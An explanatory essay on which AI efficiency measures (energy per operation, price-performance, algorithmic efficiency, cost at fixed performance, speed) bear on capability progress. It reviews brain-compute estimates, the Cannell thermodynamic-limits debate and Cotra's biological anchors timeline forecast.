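# Which efficiency measures bear on AI capability progress: energy, cost, data and speed

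## What the efficiency measures are and how they could matter

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems use electricity, chips, money, data and time to produce results, such as correct answers or working programs. An efficiency measure is the amount of result a system produces per unit of one of these inputs. Capability is what a system can do, regardless of how much of each input it uses. Forecasters often use efficiency gains to predict what AI will be able to do next, but how reliable those predictions are depends on which measure they use.

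Efficiency gains can make existing capabilities cheaper without adding new ones. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running language models (AI systems that read and write text) on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by roughly 5 to 10 times a year, while the price of running whichever model held the record rose. In their example of how both can happen, a unit of model output becomes ten times cheaper, but one more percentage point on the test takes a hundred times as much output, so the new record costs ten times what the old one did. Customers who want the record then pay more, but they get something no model could do a year earlier.

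### Training, inference and the arithmetic behind them

Developers make a model by training it, which means using a program to adjust the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Both consist mostly of arithmetic, which is usually measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and "compute" is the field's term for computation in general.

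Developers can spend compute on training a model or on running it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces a growing share of recent capability gains to techniques applied after initial training. One of these, inference-time scaling, lets a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. The same trained model can therefore give better answers when it is allowed more compute, but each answer costs more.

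### The measures and their units

| Measure | What it relates | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of hardware | Arithmetic to electricity | FLOP per joule, which equals FLOP/s per watt |
| Hardware price-performance | Arithmetic to the price of chips | FLOP/s per dollar |
| Algorithmic efficiency | A fixed result to the computation it needs, with hardware held constant | FLOP to reach a given score, usually as a ratio to an older method |
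| Price at fixed performance | A fixed score to the lowest price at which any available model reaches it | Dollars per question or per test |
| Data efficiency, or sample efficiency | A level of skill to the examples a learner needs | Examples, or tokens (word fragments) of text |
| Speed | Work to time | FLOP/s for a chip; tokens per second or minutes per task for a model |

Energy efficiency and price-performance are properties of chips, whatever software runs on them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, reaches up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt. This is an upper limit because chip makers publish peak figures, and real work falls short of them by an amount that depends on memory, networking and software.

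Sources measure price-performance in different units. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. Epoch AI's series on chips sold since 2023 counts bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An operation on 16-bit numbers therefore counts sixteen times, and comparing the two sources without converting units can produce an error of that size. Epoch AI's series also prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including the profit margin, but Google's at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which makes Google's chips look better value than an outside buyer would find them.

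Price at fixed performance is the measure closest to the user. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates it by finding the cheapest way to reach a set score at each date. In January 2025, for instance, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, cost about 30 cents a question. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall in this price to better chips, better algorithms and competition between sellers, so it can fall without any technical advance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token kept falling while the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models "reason" at length and use more tokens on each task.

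Data efficiency depends only on how much data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A learner that masters a game in 100 rounds is a hundred times as data-efficient as one that needs 10,000, even if it uses more electricity.

Speed has at least two meanings, since a chip can do arithmetic quickly and still deliver answers slowly if data reach it late. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by memory and inter-chip communication as well as arithmetic speed (FLOP/s). The choice of measure makes a large difference. By Li's estimate in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks with tools) grew nearly twice as much as its raw arithmetic capacity. The cheapest chip and the fastest are also "rarely the same", according to the research team quoted in EPCC's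 *TEAS Bench* (2026). EPCC, the Edinburgh computing centre, helped to build the team's benchmark, which runs realistic agent tasks on many kinds of chip.

### Three identities and a worked example

Three equations, true by definition, tie most of these quantities together:

- operations per second = watts × operations per joule
- operations bought = dollars × operations per dollar
- effective compute = physical computation × algorithmic efficiency

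If a company has 1,000 H100 chips that draw 700 watts each, the chips draw 700,000 watts in total. At 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, their peak speed is 9.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

The company has paid $26 million for its chips at Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 each, so each dollar has bought about 3.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. Over a 100-day training run (8.64 million seconds), each dollar of hardware yields 3.26 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the full $26 million yields about 8.5 × 10²⁴.

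Suppose its researchers find a training method that reaches the same score with half the computation. Algorithmic efficiency is then 2, relative to the old method. If the chips perform the same number of operations as before, effective compute is 1.7 × 10²⁵, the amount the old method would have needed to produce an equally good model.

Doubling any factor on the right-hand side doubles the product, but which improvement helps a company depends on what it is short of. If the local grid can supply only 350,000 watts, half the chips stand idle, and chips with twice the operations per joule would restore the full 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If power is plentiful but the company can spend only $26 million on chips, equally fast chips at the same price with twice the operations per joule would add nothing to the total. They would only halve the electricity bill, which is roughly $134,000 (at an assumed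 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding cooling), or about half a percent of the cost of the chips.

### How researchers measure capability

Efficiency measures have to be compared against a measure of capability. The basic tool for this is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the top and their scores no longer differ enough to rank them.

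The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by joining many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's account, into one scale. Models that have taken several of the same tests show which tests are harder, and a chain of such overlaps links old models to new ones that share no test. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which one can write as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

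where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences carry meaning. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported, the interesting part was the five-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

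The index has known weaknesses. Developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, and a model that excels only in a narrow field can score low. For questions of efficiency, it matters more that the formula leaves out price. Two models with the same scores get the same index value, even if one costs a cent per question and the other costs ten dollars.

The time horizon expresses an AI agent's capability in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives each AI agent six attempts at every task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

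METR (2026) describes the figure as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long an agent can work alone. Nor does it measure speed, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's chance of success varies between tasks of about two hours. It always succeeded at around a third of them, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. The human benchmark is someone new to the project, who needs longer than an experienced insider would.

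Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

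METR warned in May 2026 that its task set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's newer work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. One of these was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' proposals useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark may be weak evidence of how well a model does work that needs judgment.

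Real tests only approximate what a model can do regardless of cost. METR caps the tokens and time that an agent may use on each run, and checks afterwards whether the cap was too tight. A more efficient model can therefore pass within a cap when a wasteful one with the same underlying ability runs out of tokens or time.

### Forecasting, causing and limiting

An efficiency measure can bear on capability in three ways, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

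An efficiency measure forecasts capability if knowing its value today gives a better estimate of what models will be able to do later. It doesn't have to cause the gains in capability, just as a barometer forecasts storms without causing them. The proper evidence is a record of predictions made using the measure, compared with what happened.

An efficiency measure causes capability if raising it, with everything else held constant, lets models do more. Whether a gain has this effect depends on how it is used. If the company with the new training method spends the saving on a larger model, better algorithms have produced new capability, but if it trains the same model for half the money, they have only made that model cheaper.

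An efficiency measure limits capability if progress will stall unless the measure improves or more of the input becomes available, as with the company on the 350,000-watt connection. A limit can have no effect for years before it starts to hold back progress, so a weak correlation in the past is poor evidence that no limit exists. Bengio and colleagues name data and energy as bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030.

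Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* combines all three claims, but applies them to the amount of compute rather than to an efficiency measure. It argues that compute drives capability, so a forecaster can extend the compute trend to predict future benchmark scores, as long as investors keep paying and chips and power remain available. The scores would in turn attract more investment. The report concedes that the forecast covers only tasks on which models already show some progress, and it gives no date for AI that matches skilled people at every mental task.

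Correlation alone settles none of this, because something else may drive both the measure and capability. Spending is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI's figures for chip sales imply that buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the chips it covers in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. That is sixteen times as much. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5 times, so the computing power bought in a quarter rose about fortyfold. Models improved throughout, and a chart of capability against performance per dollar would show both climbing together. Yet with no improvement in price-performance at all, the same money would still have bought sixteen times the computing power. On such a chart efficiency would take credit for what the money did. (Some of the money may have come because the chips were better, so the split is not perfectly clean.)

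Frontier models, the most capable of their day, take more power to train each year, even though chips do more computation per joule. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* notes that demand for compute has grown faster than chip efficiency. Power use and capability therefore rise together, but power use is only a crude indicator of capability because wasted electricity adds to it without improving the models.

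One way to check for a hidden third factor is to add it to the regression. Gundlach and colleagues did this with the price of running a model, fitting test scores, on a logistic scale, first to the date alone and then to the date and price together. On GPQA Diamond, among models that offered the best score for their price, the trend over time fell from 1.30 to 0.68 once they held price fixed, so about half of the apparent progress was associated with more expensive runs. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trend fell much less, from 2.60 to 2.20. Among the seven models that set GPQA Diamond records, adding price left the trend at 1.00. The halving therefore comes from the wider group of models, and seven data points are too few to say whether it holds at the frontier.

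## Energy per computation: comparing machines with the human brain

Forecasters compared computers with the human brain long before language models existed. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip draws 700 watts. Wang (2026) writes in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* that it remains unclear why the brain is so efficient.

Some people conclude from this gap that machines are a long way from matching humans because they need so much electricity. Others conclude that the brain is already so close to what physics allows that machines may match humans but won't quickly surpass them by much. Both views depend on how much computation the brain does on 20 watts.

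### How much computation would match a brain

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. That number may be far more than necessary, since the brain is only one possible design. Carlsmith compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge there but not how few a better engineer could use.

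Carlsmith tried four methods and put most weight on one that counts the brain's signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells, or neurons, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. If a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to model each crossing, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would probably not push the total above this range.

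Carlsmith's second method starts from a brain task that computers can already do. EfficientNet-B2, a program that classifies images, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People recognize about ten images a second, so the program would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their speed. Carlsmith assumed that a classifier of fully human quality would need 100 times more, and that this kind of task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. These assumptions give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he called the inputs "very made-up". The same method gave estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s when he applied it to the retina, the light-sensing tissue of the eye.

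A third method counts the messages the brain sends, which avoids the question of what it computes. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, uses a supercomputer test that measures traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a large network that a machine can follow each second. It treats each signal across a synapse as one link followed and multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals per synapse a second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best supercomputer of 2014 reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, which was already within that range. Renting enough hardware to match the brain's estimated TEPS would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour at the prices of the time.

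Eight top supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. At that ratio, the brain's estimated TEPS converts to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is higher than most of Carlsmith's main range. But the conversion assumes that the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as a supercomputer, and Carlsmith reported the FLOP/s estimate without vetting it.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the job requires more than 10²¹. Dividing his main range by 20 watts shows how loose any comparison of energy per operation must be:

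| If matching the brain takes | Brain's implied efficiency | Brain compared with an H100 at peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule | 2.8 times less efficient |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule | 36 times more efficient |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule | 3,600 times more efficient |

An H100's peak speed is almost exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so on Carlsmith's central estimate one chip does enough arithmetic for one brain. He warned against reading a date into such a match. A computer also needs memory, and somebody has to create the software, which for AI means training it at a much greater cost in computation than running it. (Later forecasters did build dates on his estimates, by adding a model of training costs.)

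### The least energy a computation can use

Carlsmith's remaining method starts from a law of physics. A computer that erases one bit, a single 0 or 1, must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The formula is called Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer.

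At that energy per erasure, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every FLOP erased one bit, a perfect computer running on the brain's power could do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's figure is about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the multiplier circuits that chips use today. He thought the brain's work was unlikely to need more than these limits allow, but he did not consider them a strict ceiling. The brain's operations may not resemble FLOPs, and in theory a computer can do complicated work while erasing very few bits.

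At the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, nearly seven million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, put the gap at about a million in 2021 and took it as a sign that evolution had left enormous room for improvement. The physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). Riedel mentioned biological systems that move billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

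### Cannell's case that little room remains

Jacob Cannell argued the opposite in a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. In his view, the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit, known as Landauer's limit, is the wrong benchmark because no practical computer can use so little energy.

Part of the reason is that a switch that uses only the minimum energy gives the wrong result about half the time, because random heat motion can flip it. Cannell estimated that reliable switching takes up to 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), about fifty times the minimum.

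Besides switching, a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, much as a connection in an artificial neural network does. Cannell assumed that it does so with about 8 bits of precision. The brain represents these quantities as amounts of charge, which random noise blurs. By his formula, b bits of precision require about 2²ᵇ charged particles, so 8 bits require 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second use between 0.1 and 1 watt.

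Wiring adds about the same amount. The brain contains roughly a billion metres of nerve fibre. Cannell treated any wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use one bit's worth of energy to pass a signal on. In this model, the fibres need about 1 watt to carry 10 bits a second.

These minimums come to a watt or two, compared with the roughly 10 watts that Cannell attributed to the brain's computing. By his figures, the brain is therefore within about a factor of ten of the maximum energy efficiency for a computer of its kind. He thought that GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI) were within a factor of ten to a hundred of their limit.

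Cannell then turned to takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the limit allows, chips could still improve a millionfold after matching it. That would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, or much less if AI systems did the engineering. But if the brain is close to the limit, chips that match it will have little room left to improve, so takeoff will be slower. Cannell also expected the most efficient future machines to resemble brains, with memory and arithmetic in the same place, because moving data uses the most energy.

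He did not conclude from this that human-level AI was far off. If physics prevents the brain from doing much more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, GPUs already do enough arithmetic to match it, and he said the main obstacle was not knowing the right algorithms. His claim about energy therefore supported both an early arrival of human-level AI and a slow takeoff.

### The dispute over the physics

*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) offered money for an in-depth examination of Cannell's claims. Most of the argument that followed was about whether his minimums are set by physics or only by present engineering.

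*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the forum member DaemonicSigil, disputes all three of Cannell's energy minimums. A reliable bit needs a large store of energy, but a machine can recover most of it when it erases the bit. A computer also doesn't have to multiply using amounts of charge. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.32 electronvolts, roughly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving data has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its contents any distance without using any.

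Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, including brains and GPUs, which turn all the energy of each bit into heat. Reversible computers, which recover that energy, are mostly theoretical. He agreed that he should always say "limits for conventional computation". This restriction makes his case much weaker over the long run, because the fast takeoff he wanted to rule out involves AI systems that invent new hardware. The narrower claim may still hold for chips that factories can make in the next few years.

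Yudkowsky raised a different difficulty in the prize thread. Each signal across a synapse involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, and thousands of ions that the cell must then pump back out. He couldn't see how such a process might come within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell answered that the particles give the multiplication its precision, and that his formula predicts roughly the number biologists observe.

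The weak point in that answer is the assumed 8-bit precision. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits to learn, and he also cited measurements of about 5 bits in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Since the number of particles grows as 2²ᵇ, where b is the number of bits, a 5-bit synapse needs only about 1,000 particles, 1/64 as many as an 8-bit one.

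The wiring claim fared worst. Ege Erdil, one of the contestants, suggested testing it on a real cable, and another contestant did the calculation for a 100-metre coaxial cable. With a one-watt input signal, the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second and loses 0.906 watts as heat. That is less than 0.06 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell's lower bound was about 10. Wires on real chips do use 10 to 100, but the second contestant attributed this to engineering constraints.

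Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI safety researcher, explained why the tile picture fails. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises slowly enough, it rises along the whole wire at once. No tile copies a bit from its neighbour, so Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit doesn't apply.

The prize went to four of Cannell's critics, including Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes. According to the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the organizer had once given a talk in favour of Cannell's view and was now "much more skeptical", though he still valued Cannell's account of the trade-offs between size, speed and energy. He judged as a layman and rewarded technical arguments for novelty rather than correctness, so the award is weak evidence about the physics. The cable calculation is stronger evidence because anyone can check it.

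### Does the energy gap matter?

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Byrnes wrote that he thought Cannell was wrong about wires but didn't think the disagreement directly mattered for the risk from AI. Another participant in the prize thread basically accepted Cannell's technical claims but found them far from sufficient to rule out a fast takeoff. A machine only as efficient as the brain could still be far larger than a brain, and its owner could make thousands of copies.

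A machine may not need to match the brain's efficiency. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo called that efficiency "almost zero evidence" that transformative AI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce efficient, complicated designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work nearly as well. Birds, for example, fly a long way on very little food, but an airliner that burns far more energy is faster and carries hundreds of people.

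A machine can use far more power than the human brain and still cost less in electricity than a worker costs in wages. The brain uses 20 watts, which over the 18 years from birth to adulthood comes to about 3,150 kilowatt-hours, or $315 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a machine that draws 100 times the brain's power, or 2 kilowatts, uses 20 cents' worth of electricity an hour, and one that draws 1,000 times as much uses $2 worth. A machine would have to draw 10,000 times the brain's power, or 200 kilowatts, before its electricity cost as much as a worker paid $20 an hour.

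Cannell accepted this. He expected early human-level AI to use about 1 kilowatt per copy, 100 times his figure for the brain, but wrote that the difference wouldn't matter much because human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they run on. He and Kokotajlo agreed that a billionfold disadvantage would stop a project but a hundredfold or thousandfold one would not. Energy efficiency can therefore limit capability in principle, but a hundredfold or thousandfold gap is too small to do so through the price of electricity.

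Electricity is only a small part of what a machine costs, however. About three H100s draw two kilowatts, and they cost some $74,000 at Epoch AI's 2025 price. Spread over four years of constant use, that is about $2.10 an hour, ten times the cost of the electricity. Cooling adds to the power bill. For 1 kilowatt, Cannell allowed $2,000 a year for power and cooling, more than double the price of the electricity alone at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and up to $20,000 a year to rent the chips.

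His figures also depend on running about 1,000 copies of the same model together. A brain-sized network would not fit in one GPU's memory, and he estimated that the roughly 1,000 GPUs needed to hold it could run 1,000 copies as easily as one. A buyer who wanted a single copy would still have to pay for nearly all of the GPUs.

The 100-day training run in the earlier example, on 1,000 H100s, uses 1.68 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as 530 human brains use by the age of 18. But a company can copy the trained model any number of times, while each child has to learn from the start. Divided among 10,000 copies, the training energy is 168 kilowatt-hours per copy, about a twentieth of what one brain uses by 18.

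Energy efficiency matters more for a machine that has to carry its own power supply. Cannell called it extremely important for robots. A 2-kilowatt computer would drain a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in an hour, even if the robot used no energy to move.

### Energy per finished task

Operations per joule is a poor guide to what a user gets, because a machine and a person may need very different numbers of operations for the same task. Energy per completed task would be a fairer comparison, but the result depends heavily on what one counts.

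A programming task at GPT-5's time horizon takes a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes. The person's brain uses about 46 watt-hours in that time, and the whole body uses perhaps five times as much. Suppose an AI agent finishes the task in half an hour on a server with eight H100s, which together draw 5,600 watts. If the agent has the server to itself, it uses 2,800 watt-hours, about 60 times as much as the brain. If the server runs 100 such agents at once, each uses 28 watt-hours, which is less than the brain uses. If half of those attempts fail, the agents use 56 watt-hours for each success.

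The number of agents sharing the server changes this result a hundredfold, which is more than the gap between the chip and the brain on Carlsmith's central estimate. A sound comparison would also have to measure the energy used for cooling, count the human effort spent checking the agent's work, and hold the quality of the output constant.

### Brains as a guide to AI design

Researchers still look to the brain for ways to save energy. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) grant that AI has "achieved remarkable capabilities" but object to its energy use on environmental, economic and social grounds. They look for principles to borrow from the brain's architecture, signals and ways of learning. They think people overlook that the brain uses nearly the same power whatever it is doing, perhaps because it does useful background work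 at rest that reduces the energy needed for active thinking. An AI system that borrowed these principles would do what existing systems do with less electricity.

In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) propose many ways to reduce AI's energy use, such as chips whose artificial neurons use power only when they fire, or circuits that shut down when a task doesn't need them. They concede that several of these ideas would bring little benefit on today's GPUs, so the savings depend on new hardware. They also doubt that language models are intelligent, and argue that the superintelligent "Agent 4" of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, would use so much energy that it is "very likely physically impossible with current chip architectures".

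They give no calculation for Agent 4, and their energy figures don't provide one. They cite an estimate that mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. That estimate uses data from the Blue Brain Project, which set out to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, so it reflects the energy needed to copy the brain's biology. Carlsmith asked what it takes to do the brain's tasks, and most of the biology may be unnecessary for that.

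They also put the energy bill for running ChatGPT 3.5 at about $700,000 a day. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy a constant 290 megawatts, enough to run more than 400,000 H100s at full power. The $700,000 more plausibly includes the price of the computers as well as the electricity.

Energy supply still limits how many copies of an AI system can run at once. If a human-level AI needed 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power, a data center with one gigawatt available could run 50,000 copies. Cannell estimates that the world produces a little under 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million copies. Such limits could slow a scenario that depends on vast numbers of AI workers, but they would rule out a single highly capable system only if it needed a large part of a power grid to itself.

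## Cost per computation: the biological anchors forecast

A forecaster can combine an estimate of the brain's computing speed with a trend in computer prices to predict when a given sum will buy a computer that fast. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used this method in *Mind Children* (1988). He worked out how much arithmetic a computer needs to match the retina, scaled the answer up to the whole brain and got 10¹³ operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), put the brain at 10¹⁶ operations a second, expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020, and predicted human-level AI for 2029.

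Moravec was roughly right about the hardware. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations a second in the early 2000s, and $1,000 buys about 3.8 × 10¹³ at the H100's 2025 price. (Kurzweil expected about 260 times as much for 2020.) But no supercomputer of 2010 could do what a person can, because nobody had the software. Moravec's calculation left out the computation needed to produce that software through training.

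Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called "Bio Anchors", estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The report, which Cotra wrote as a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, became the best-known attempt to use the price of computation to forecast when advanced AI will arrive.

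### How much computation training might take

Cotra began with the computation needed to train such a system using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the figure, so she took six guesses from biology and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Training needs about as much computation as | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Evolution | all animal brains performed over the course of evolution | 10% |
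| Genome | it takes to train a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Neural network, short horizon | it takes to train a brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |

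The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI notes that Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years (about a billion seconds). That is a few times the 3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. The evolution anchor is much larger. According to a textbook chapter by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, its median is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, because Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

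For the neural-network anchors, the calculation is roughly

training FLOP = F × H × D

where F is the computation the network performs per second of experience, D is the number of examples it needs, and H is the horizon, the seconds of experience that each example takes. Take F as 10¹⁵ and D as 22 trillion, which a reader of the report gave as its median. If the network can learn from one-second examples, training takes 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If each example takes an hour, training takes 8 × 10³¹, and if each takes a month, 6 × 10³⁴. Cotra used wide ranges for all these inputs. The combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out.

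### When a developer could afford it

Three trends then determine how quickly developers approach the requirement. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out Cotra's assumptions for the years from 2025:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 1.32 times as much each year.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, a gain of 1.2 to 1.4 times a year.
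- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending on such runs then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, after which it grows only as fast as the economy.

A simplified calculation for 2050 shows how these fit together. Cotra's model started with 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025. Ten halvings of the price raise that to about 4 × 10²⁰. By then spending has reached its ceiling, about $500 billion if an economy of $21 trillion in 2020 grows by 3% a year. The largest possible run is therefore about 2 × 10³² FLOP. If better algorithms halve the compute required every three years from 2020, that run is equivalent to about 1,000 times as much compute, or 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, using 2020 methods.

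Cotra's best-guess model gave a probability of about 46% that the computation needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050, compared with 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100. Her overall judgment was close to this forecast. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that her median had been about 2050.

That update moved the median to 2040 and gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Cotra changed her forecast mainly because she had come to think a less capable system would be enough. She had earlier pictured a system that could do nearly all the work of remote employees, especially scientists. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since the resulting systems could develop the rest. She also argued that short-horizon training might be enough for this, because a programming model doesn't need to learn new skills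 as efficiently as a person does.

She corrected the hardware figures too. Newer chips were 2 to 3 times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these changes raised her estimate for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At her assumed rate of price decline, a tenfold error in the starting point equals about eight years of progress.

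### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and machines use resources in such different ways that forecasters can't use the brain's consumption to predict when AI will arrive. Nobody would expect human-level AI to appear as soon as engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He thought matching the brain's computation was no better a guide, because the amount of computation a task needs depends on the method, which researchers keep changing.

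Cotra's model allows for better algorithms, but only as a steady trend. The writer Scott Alexander, reviewing the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), took Yudkowsky's point to be that the model left out paradigm shifts, new methods that abruptly change how much computation is required. At the growth rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, a discovery that cut the required computation a thousandfold would bring her date forward by about eight years, and nobody could have predicted it from chip prices.

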